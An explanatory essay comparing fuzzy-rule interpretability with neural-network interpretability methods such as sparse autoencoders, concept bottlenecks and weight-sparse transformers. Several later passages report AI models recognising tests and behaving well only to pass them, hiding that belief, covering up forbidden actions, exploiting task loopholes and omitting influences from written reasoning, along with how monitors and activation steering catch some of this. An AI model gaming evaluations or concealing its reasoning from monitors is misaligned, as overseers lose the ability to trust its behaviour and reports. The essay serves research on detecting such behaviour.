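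ANFIS, the standard method for training a fuzzy system, minimises only prediction error. Sparse autoencoders minimise the sum of reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, so their training does reward simplicity. But the penalty, like the number of rules that fire in a fuzzy system, roughly measures how much a reader has to look at for one result. Neither part of the sum measures whether a person could name the features.

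### Labels and their scores

Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Even reading their labels, at ten seconds each, would take a person nine and a half years without a break, so researchers have a language model write them. They run the network on a large collection of text, pick out the passages on which a feature is most active, and ask the language model what these passages have in common. One label that Amodei quotes is "genres of music that express discontent".

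Researchers then have to check the labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three ways to do so, all of which use a language model that sees the label:

- In simulation, it predicts how active the feature will be at each point in a text. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activity.
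- In detection, it picks out the passages in which the feature is active.
- In fuzzing, which has nothing to do with fuzzy sets, it sees passages with some words marked and judges whether those are the words that activate the feature.

Simulation takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use one of the other two methods. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used detection to score labels for tens of thousands of features, testing each label on 100 passages where the feature was active and 100 where it was inactive. The average score was 0.72. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. If the score is the share of correct answers, the average label led to 144 correct answers out of 200, compared with about 100 for random guessing.

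Fuzzy researchers would call this a test of cointension, which is whether a label matches a reader's concept. Here the language model takes the reader's place. Unlike the logical test of Mencar and colleagues, this test would catch a fan with the labels "cool" and "hot" swapped. Anyone could show a language model the word "hot" and 200 temperatures, ask which ones it fits, and compare the answers with the curve. Millions of labels can be tested this way, which is an advantage over anything the fuzzy field had in its first decades.

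A language model may understand a feature's label differently from the person who has to act on it. The label also describes only when the feature is active, not what the network does as a result, so it is like a rule with a condition but no conclusion. Labels based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly may not hold for other data. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron, but the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence in a different collection of text.

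### Features in a network that has learned nothing

If good labels show that researchers have uncovered what a network learned, a network that has learned nothing should get bad ones. Heap and colleagues tested this on open language models from the Pythia family, choosing ones with between 70 million and 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. They replaced those numbers with random ones of the same average and spread, which destroys everything a model has learned. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, with new noise each time a word appeared.

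They trained autoencoders on all these versions, drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder, and had another language model label and score them. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. Other researchers had found that scores could be used to distinguish trained from random networks with only one layer, and that autoencoders extracted much more meaning from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. So the scores sometimes reflect learning, but the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as the language models grew.

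A random network can produce good labels because it scrambles the same word in roughly the same way every time. A feature may therefore respond only to the word "bridge", and labeling it that way is correct. Heap and colleagues suggest that ordinary text already has the sparse structure that autoencoders are designed to find, and that random networks preserve or even strengthen it, though they do not settle which.

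Most fuzzy indexes would behave similarly. If we keep the original fan's three temperature sets but draw the speeds at random, say 70, 5 and 30 percent, the fan is useless. It still has three rules, a total rule length of 3 and an average of 1.75 fired rules, and its sets have not moved. The rules also describe the useless fan correctly. In either case, a good score means that the words fit the parts, though the parts may do nothing of interest.

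Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate the trained networks from the random ones. It is the entropy of a feature's activity over different words,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on word i. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds only to "bridge" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers deal with more abstract ideas. In random networks, features mostly stuck to one or a few words. But entropy was also high in the control, where the features meant nothing, so it is informative only alongside a good label score.

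The experiment covers one family of models and one labelling system. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders have found something in a trained network. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing. They recommend that researchers routinely run the same test on a random network, which takes little effort compared with a study of human readers.

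### A different list each time

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and Paulo and Belrose examined how much the result depends on them. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small Pythia model, with the same text in the same order, changing only the starting numbers. Each had 32,768 features. They then paired each feature with one in the other autoencoder to maximize the average similarity, much as Mencar and Castiello paired fuzzy rules to measure their stability. A pair counted as shared if its two features had a similarity of at least 0.7 out of 1 both in how the autoencoders detect them and in how they use them to rebuild activations.

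Only 42 percent of the features were shared. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35 percent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had poor labels, but some had good ones. Paulo and Belrose chose these examples to show the contrast:

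| Label in one autoencoder | Score | Label of its match in the other | Score | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country abbreviations in US Supreme Court citations | 0.87 | Characters inside longer, often foreign words | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations | 0.85 | Punctuation marks | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Percent signs after numbers | 0.95 | Percent signs after numbers | 0.97 | 0.75 |
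| Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" | 0.94 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The feature for Supreme Court citations is easy to understand, but someone who had trained only the other autoencoder might never have learned of it. This matters for safety because some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features and then check, for example, that the model would never lie. If a search of the list finds no feature for deception, one might still have appeared in another training run.

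Some of the instability comes from the choice of method. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty shared more features with each other than TopK autoencoders did, and earlier studies of a smaller model found that more than 90 percent of features were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, but adding features reduced it, which counts against the hope that a big enough autoencoder will find everything. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argued that an autoencoder can function well without reproducible features.

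Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of what the network "truly" uses. Two descriptions can differ without either being false. The rule bases of the original fan and the minus-10 fan, for example, both correctly describe how to compute the same speeds. But anyone who treats one rule base as the only possible account of the fan will draw conclusions that the other contradicts.

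### Features only approximate the network

A reader who has a fuzzy system's rules, curves and arithmetic has the whole calculation that sets the fan's speed, even if the rules are badly worded. A list of a neural network's features is a second model's description of the network, and the network doesn't use that description to compute its output.

To see how much the description leaves out, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the network and run the rest of it. They often report the resulting increase in prediction error as a share of the increase that comes from replacing the activations with zeros. Zeros damage the network so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. For example, if the error is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the rebuilt activations and 12 with zeros, the share is 0.2 / 10, so the autoencoder seems to have lost only 2 percent.

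*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) proposed a harsher comparison, based on how much less computing power it would take to train an equally bad model. By that estimate, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features interact across layers requires inserting several autoencoders at once, which may reduce performance further. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed with the general point but replied that converting error into computing power is difficult.

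The estimate is from 2024, and autoencoders have improved since. However, Nanda and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) still describes a significant error that "shows no signs of going away".

Tekin's fuzzy rules also only approximate the black box they imitate, but a user can find the cases where the two disagree. Researchers can measure how much of a network's activity a sparse autoencoder misses, but they don't have a name for what the missing part contains.

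### Interventions and audits

Good labels and a small error don't show whether a feature influences what the network does. Researchers can test this by changing the feature's strength while the network is running. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations. A feature that merely correlated with mentions of the bridge would not have had this effect.

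Anthropic has also traced groups of features that work together, called circuits. Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas and "capital" together lead to Austin. A circuit like this is much closer to a rule with a condition and a conclusion than a label is. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

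Interventions can be hard to interpret when parts depend on each other. At 27 degrees, the original fan's warm rule contributes 0.4 × 40 = 16 percentage points and its hot rule contributes 0.6 × 90 = 54, for a total of 70. Deleting the warm rule speeds the fan up to 90 percent rather than slowing it to 54, because the program divides by the sum of the strengths and only the hot rule's strength is left. Neural networks have a related problem called self-repair. When researchers disable one part, other parts make up for it, so the output may hardly change even though the disabled part mattered. Nanda and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to fully understanding networks.

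Planting a fault and asking people to find it gives a clearer result, because whoever planted it knows the right answer. In an exercise at Anthropic, one team trained a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams looked for it. More than one team found it, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. Pickering and colleagues proposed a similar test for ship inspectors, using false predictions instead of a trained flaw, but have not yet run it. Mechanistic interpretability is ahead of most fuzzy research in this respect, since most fuzzy research asked people for their opinion of the rules.

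Interpretability has also helped with real models. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to being tested and subtracted it. When they reran the tests, the rate rose to about 8 percent. This was only a partial remedy, but the original tests alone would have given a false picture of the model.

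### Simple methods often do as well

Researchers obtained the direction that worked on Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on a single contrasting prompt, not by using a sparse autoencoder. They can add or remove the resulting pattern, called a steering vector, to change the model's behaviour. Google DeepMind notes that features from autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on making them cleaner.

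Its own researchers had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had similar disappointments. They expected a classifier built on a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Using features to make a model forget something also worked poorly. Autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving this research a lower priority.

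Nanda and colleagues think they would have learned this sooner if they had not measured progress by the Pareto front between reconstruction error and sparsity. Better autoencoders kept moving the front, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what lower error would let people do. Fuzzy systems researchers spent much longer than a year on their own fronts, between prediction error and the number of rules, and also struggled to say how useful a point on the front was to a reader.

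These results are evidence against using features for tasks that someone can specify in advance. Researchers who know what they are looking for can collect examples of it and train a probe or compute a steering vector, but they can't do that for something they haven't thought of. The team still considers autoencoders powerful for finding things researchers didn't anticipate, and credits them with helping to reveal a hidden goal, planning ahead, and internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person or thing.

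### Reading activations as sentences

A newer method translates activations directly into prose instead of using a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns activations into a written description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The pair is rewarded when the rebuilt activations are close to the real ones, so the description has to carry information about them.

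Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so in its answers, and other methods supported the finding. In trials with deliberately misaligned models, AI agents that had these descriptions found the problem more often than agents with other tools, and sometimes found it without access to the data that had caused it.

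Such a description is far easier to read than a list of numbered features, and it can express ideas for which no single feature exists. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being understandable or true. The tuned fan's "warm" drifted past "hot" because training checked only the output. Similarly, two networks that train together could come to use a word in a sense that no human reader shares and still rebuild the activations just as well. Both networks start as copies of a model that uses words normally, which should help, but the fan's sets also started in sensible places. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training, which is some evidence against serious drift.

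Other researchers are improving tools that read out single concepts. Anthropic's "J-lens" averages many measurements of how small changes in a layer's activity carry through the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that leaves out the groups of activations that give poor readings and filters out spurious words. This version more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the result as preliminary, like an experiment a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

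The start-up Goodfire has returned to studying single neurons, which it says are more interpretable than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises the evidence. In one type of network, Goodfire could remove the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations and increase the prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons also seemed to have only one function, and automatic descriptions could predict their behaviour. If this holds for the leading commercial models, researchers could name parts that the network itself uses, without relying on an autoencoder's approximation. Outsiders can't yet tell whether it does, because companies keep the designs of those models secret.

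### What the laboratories want from interpretability

Amodei argued in April 2025 that interpretability's long-term aim should be a kind of brain scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses in its safeguards. Researchers mostly judge AI models by their behaviour, which Amodei compares to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them, because a model that deceives people would also behave well when watched. Amodei bet that such an "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

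A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following single molecules. Their main argument is that an explanation a person can grasp, perhaps a paragraph long, can't capture everything in a leading model, which takes up terabytes. If it could, nobody would have needed such a large model. The explanation will tend to leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often lie. They also list a decade of methods that looked promising and then disappointed. One produced maps of the important parts of an image, but the maps hardly changed when researchers randomised layers of the network.

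The argument about size is strong against the hope of a complete explanation, and fuzzy systems researchers came to much the same conclusion when their rule bases reached thousands of rules. It is weaker against explanations of one behaviour at a time. A paragraph can't describe everything Sonnet 4.5 computes, but a short sentence was enough to explain why it had passed its tests. Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", which is hard to maintain after that audit. But they recommend working with broad patterns of activity across many neurons, and a steering vector is such a pattern, so the audit supports their choice of method more than their verdict on the field.

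By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had given up full reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now starts with a safety problem, chooses a task on current models as a proxy for it, and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. Such a task gives researchers a clearer result than a sparsity score, but the team warns that it can also mislead. A lie detector might get a perfect test score by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and then miss any model that deceives more carefully.

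People are still interested in understanding the parts of networks. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with the start-up Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

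Anthropic, which had been the most prominent supporter of the ambitious programme, announced its own change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by taking them apart into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is turning out to be feasible.

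Lindsey also gives reasons related to the models themselves. Companies have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

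Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activity into text, but according to Lindsey these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They fall well short of the 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems. A monitor can still be useful if it catches some problems that other checks miss. But the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a model is safe, and investigators need to confirm any alarm by other means, as they did with Opus 4.6.

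## Models built to be readable

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features they can name in a network that has already been trained. Some designers try to avoid that search by choosing named concepts before training, putting fuzzy rules inside the network, or removing so many connections that people can trace the rest. Rudin's argument for simple models doesn't cover photographs and text, so designs that handle them usually keep a neural network for part of the job. How much someone learns from reading such a model depends on which part is readable and how training changes that part.

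### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two stages. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives the formula:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, such as a photograph of a bird. The function g, usually a neural network, turns it into a list ĉ of scores for concepts that people have named, such as "striped wing". The function f then predicts the label ŷ, in this case the species, from those scores alone. If f is simple, such as a weighted sum, people can read it. They can't read g, but they can check its scores against labelled photographs. They can also correct a wrong score and rerun f.

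This resembles a hierarchical fuzzy system whose intermediate variables have names, which is what Magdalena asked for. Whether the names stay accurate depends partly on how the designer trains the two stages. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways:

- In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and never sees g's scores.
- In sequential training, the designer trains g first, and f then learns from its scores.
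- In joint training, both learn at once, and the program minimises a weighted sum of the errors in the concepts and the errors in the labels.

### Scores that carry extra information

The main weakness of these models is leakage, in which a concept's score carries information beyond what its name describes. Suppose a model has to tell apart two bird species, A and B. Both have striped wings, so the concept "striped wing" shouldn't help. But g could give every A a score of 0.9 and every B a score of 0.8. All these scores round to "yes", which is correct, but f can still identify every bird by checking whether its score is above 0.85.

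*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the label when you know only the yes-or-no concepts c, and H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty when you also know the exact scores. In the example, "yes, striped" leaves two equally likely species, or 1 bit of uncertainty, and the exact scores leave none. The leakage is the difference, 1 bit, which is all the information needed to identify the species.

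Joint training favors this leakage. By the usual measure, guessing between two equally likely species gives an error of 0.69 per photograph. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8, where a perfect score would be 1, give an average error of 0.16. If both kinds of error have equal weight and f separates scores above 0.85 from those below it sharply enough, the leaky model has the lower total error.

Anyone who reads f will conclude that A has more strongly striped wings than B. Worse, if a user sees in a photograph that B's wing is striped and corrects the score to 1, the correction will turn a right answer into a wrong one.

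The tuned fan had a similar fault, because training changed what "warm" meant, but anyone can see that fault by plotting the curve. The leak in the stripe score is harder to catch. The obvious test is to compare the score's yes-or-no answers with people's, and the leaky score passes it. Nobody can plot g, because it takes in thousands of pixels.

### Measuring and reducing leakage

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two measures of leakage to four designs. Concept-task leakage is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. Interconcept leakage is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do.

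| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| CBM (ordinary concept bottleneck) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

CEM represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score, to recover accuracy that an ordinary bottleneck loses. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these richer representations tend to amplify leakage, and in the table CEM leaks nearly twice as much as the ordinary design on both measures. The table reports only one training run of each design, so small differences mean little.

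ECBM appears almost free of leakage, but only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain its answers. A designer who chose the model with the lowest leakage would pick the only one in the table without a working bottleneck.

Other designs add a side channel that gives f an unrestricted summary of the input along with the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts this as leakage too. Even if each concept score reflected only its own concept, f's output could still depend mostly on the summary.

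Measuring leakage is also harder than counting rules, because someone has to estimate how much information a score contains. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) made this estimate with trained classifiers and found that the choice of classifier affects how stable the result is. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the leakage, and left real datasets for later work.

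The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it to f. In the bird example, both scores become 1, which removes the leakage but leaves the model's predictions no more accurate than guesses. With joint training, g could still pass on extra information through wrong answers about the stripes, but comparing its answers with the true labels would reveal the errors.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes rounding as an ad hoc version of a more general idea, the information bottleneck. A representation of a concept should be sufficient, keeping all the information about the concept, and minimal, containing nothing else. The stripe scores of 0.9 and 0.8 are sufficient but not minimal. Designers usually penalize the extra information during training but, as with overlapping fuzzy sets, some leakage will remain if it reduces the error enough.

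None of these remedies gives the model a concept that distinguishes A from B. If the list of concepts leaves out something important, the designer has to choose between a less accurate model and a leaky one. The leaky model can be reasonable when accuracy matters most, as long as nobody relies on the concept names to explain or correct its answers. A better solution is to find out what the list is missing. A large gap in accuracy between rounded and unrounded scores suggests that the list is incomplete.

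### Fuzzy rules on features without names

Fuzzy systems researchers have also combined their rules with neural networks. In *DCNFIS*, Yeganejou, Honari and colleagues (2023) replaced the final layers of image-recognition networks with a modified version of ANFIS. The remaining layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the fuzzy part has one rule for each class of image. The rule for coats has roughly this form: "if feature 1 is near this value and feature 2 is near that value, and so on, the score for 'coat' is this weighted sum of the features".

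This barely reduced accuracy. Only two of ten comparisons with ordinary networks showed a statistically significant difference. The fuzzy version scored 93.02 percent to the ordinary network's 93.13 in one, and 77.53 percent to 78.50 in the other.

But the features have no names, so reading the rules is no longer enough to understand them. Yeganejou and colleagues acknowledge that a translation into rules covers only the outputs of the last image-processing layer, not how the network gets from pixels to those outputs. They therefore explain the rules with pictures. For each rule, they find the most typical training image and make a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that count most for or against the network's answer.

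These maps helped the researchers find a fault. The maps for sandals, sneakers and boots showed the faint outline of a long-sleeved top, which was not in the images. The cause was a common preparation step that subtracts the average image from every image. Four of the ten classes of clothing were tops of some kind, so the average looked like one. Leaving out this step raised accuracy on test images by 0.4 percentage points.

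One typical image can't represent a varied class, however. The T-shirt class also includes sleeveless tops. Yeganejou and colleagues picked out 32 of these, and the network classified 31 correctly. But the tops didn't closely resemble the rule's typical image, so the rule's explanation didn't fit them. The maps should also have to pass the randomisation test, which Hendrycks and Hiscott noted that some maps of this kind fail.

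The rules have a mathematical problem as well. The network adds the logarithm of a rule's strength to the formula in the rule's conclusion. With a single feature x, a rule might have a fuzzy set centred at 2 and the conclusion 3x. Its score would be

−½(x − 2)² + 3x = −½(x − 5)² + 10.5.

So "if x is near 2, the score is 3x" gives the same result for every image as "if x is near 5, the score is 10.5". Data can't show which centre is right, just as data could not distinguish the original fan from the minus-10 fan. The typical image may change with the centre too, because it depends on the region that the rule's fuzzy sets cover. (The paper's listing of the algorithm also divides each logarithm by the sum of them all, which would favour the rules that fit worst, but its gradient formulas leave out this step.)

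*Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules* (Fumanal-Idocin, Jamalifard and Andreu-Perez, 2026) presents rules with readable conditions but unreadable conclusions. It uses CLIP, a network that turns a text into 512 numbers, and sorts the results into a few clusters. It then evolves fuzzy rules that predict a text's cluster from qualities such as how positive or subjective the text is. The curves that define "low", "medium" and "high" stay fixed during tuning. But a rule ends with something like "the text belongs to cluster 2", and someone still has to work out what the texts in cluster 2 have in common.

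About five fuzzy rules were enough to predict the clusters of 51 comments by stroke patients about their exercises with an average accuracy of 64 to 70 percent. On film reviews, the average was only 44 to 47 percent, even when the researchers limited the task to 1,000 similar reviews. The main problem was probably that the qualities in the rules' conditions had little to do with how CLIP arranged the reviews, since a strong conventional method reached only 40 percent on the full set, compared with 36 percent for the fuzzy rules.

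### Rules with one input at a time

*FAME* (Gökmen, Güven and Kumbasar, 2025) avoids the explosion in the number of rules by giving each input its own small fuzzy system. Each system has five rules, each with a single condition, and the model adds up the systems' outputs. A reader can plot every input's contribution as a curve, much like the fan's bent line.

The model also limits how much its fuzzy sets can overlap during training. In an earlier version without this limit, the sets overlapped so much that several could have had the same name. In FAME, the centres of neighbouring sets are always four standard deviations apart, so at most two sets are noticeably active at once. Neighbouring sets cross at a membership degree of only 0.14, which gives the same weak coverage as in the desalination model. But at the peak of each set, the neighbours' degrees are almost zero, so each rule correctly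 describes its input's contribution there. This prevents the kind of compensation that made the minus-10 fan unreadable.

Most of this readability depends on the input having a name, but FAME usually doesn't apply its rules to the original inputs. A projection layer first mixes them:

Z = WX + b,

where X is the list of original inputs, W a table of weights, b a list of constants and Z a shorter list of mixtures. For a fan that responds to heat and humidity, one mixture might be

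z = 0.8 × temperature − 0.5 × humidity,

with both inputs measured in standard deviations from their averages. A very hot and humid room, at 2 and 2, has z = 0.6. So does a room with average temperature and dry air, at 0 and −1.2. The rule "if z is high, the fan is fast" has to treat the two rooms alike, and no ordinary word describes what they share.

Gökmen and colleagues tested the model with and without the projection. The table shows the model's errors on a scale where always predicting the average would score about 100. For the version with mixtures, they report the best result from 2, 4 or 8 mixtures, which gives that version a slight advantage.

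| Dataset | FAME with mixtures | FAME with original inputs | Ordinary fuzzy system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 65.3 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| AIDS | 71.2 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Boston housing | 44.9 | 43.1 | 42.0 |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 44.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| White wine | 80.7 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| Concrete strength | 39.0 | 38.9 | 36.0 |

On five of the six datasets, a designer could keep the original inputs and lose little or no accuracy. On the Parkinson's data, however, mixing the inputs nearly halves the error. That model uses 160 of its 296 adjustable numbers to combine 19 inputs into 8 mixtures, so a reader would need to study more than half of the numbers before reaching the first rule.

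Gökmen and colleagues argue that the weights in W directly show how important each input is. But a weight only shows how much an input contributes to a mixture, and the output also depends on how the rules respond to that mixture. An input with a large weight has little effect if the rules for its mixture all give nearly the same output. In some cases, training also left a single fuzzy set covering a mixture's whole range. This makes the model simpler, as the researchers say, but it reduces the rule to a straight-line formula, and the word in its condition has no effect.

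### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe small transformers that OpenAI trained on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. After every training step, the program set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. These models have no named inputs or concepts.

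Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing which quotation mark should end a piece of text. A program found each circuit by freezing as many parts of the network as it could at their average activity while the rest still performed the task well enough. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

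The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and a later component copies its value to the end of the text. A person could write this as two rules, "if the text opened with a double mark, close it with a double mark" and the equivalent for single marks. Unlike Tekin's fuzzy rules for a black box, these rules come from components inside the model that performs the task.

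Another circuit counts brackets to decide how to close a list in Python code. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. When they tried long lists, both the full model and ordinary models of similar ability made the mistake. This is better evidence than a favourable rating from readers, because Gao and colleagues used the explanation to predict a failure that nobody had yet observed, which Assilian had not managed with the steam engine.

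However, Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The quotation circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 such connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their account add another 1,217. The researchers think the bracket circuit would be hard to trace for someone who didn't already know the task.

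A sparse model needs between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Fuzzy researchers drew this trade-off as a Pareto front. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes circuits smaller and predictions better. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they consider it infeasible to build leading models this way.

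The researchers hope instead to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and search them for patterns that also occur in ordinary networks. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two. In a first test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. Gao, the lead author, writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that a downside of the method is having to train an interpretable model from scratch, but that the team accepts this because the method makes the circuits so clean.

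### Small circuits and true ones

A small circuit may still misrepresent the network. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced OpenAI's main results but found evidence that the circuits do not match what the full models compute. This can happen because the program searches for parts that can do the task when everything else is frozen, and the full network may do the task in another way.

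Gao and colleagues checked that damaging only the circuit severely harms the network's performance. This shows that the network needs those parts, but they could still play a different role when the rest of the network is active. Gao and colleagues accept that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and that circuit size is only a proxy for how well people can understand a circuit.

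Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of circuits. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places as short computer-readable conditions, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To score a condition, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the condition held:

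recovery = 1 − (E_f − E₀) / (E_off − E₀).

E₀ is the model's normal prediction error, E_off is the error with the weight off everywhere, and E_f is the error with the weight on only where the condition holds. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.001, the recovery is 0.9, so the condition accounts for 90 percent of the weight's effect. The researchers required a recovery of at least 75 percent in this test and at most 25 percent in the reverse test, where the weight was on only where the condition did not hold. They excluded conditions that held for more than half of the text, because a condition that is always true would recover the whole effect without explaining it.

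| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the Pythia model, 12 percent of the nonzero weights seemed to have a good description on the original text, but almost none of those descriptions held up reliably on new text. Sparse models did far better on the strictest test, which is good evidence that sparsity makes some weights easier to describe. But even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable description.

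Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that a weight of zero is trivially interpretable, so the great majority of weights in sparse models have an explanation. That is true but explains little about how the model works, because the zeros do nothing. A reader needs to understand the nonzero weights. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the share that passed by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

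These models are very small and write simple stories or predict bits of code, so it is too early to say whether the advantage lasts in larger ones. In image networks, sparse training has made circuits smaller, with about 2.5 times fewer connections, but it has not made individual neurons more selective or their features easier to interpret.

### Written reasoning under pressure

The easiest part of a current language model to read is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Nobody has to name a feature or draw a curve to read it, and developers use it to watch for misbehaviour. But the reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer, as Anthropic warned about models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025).

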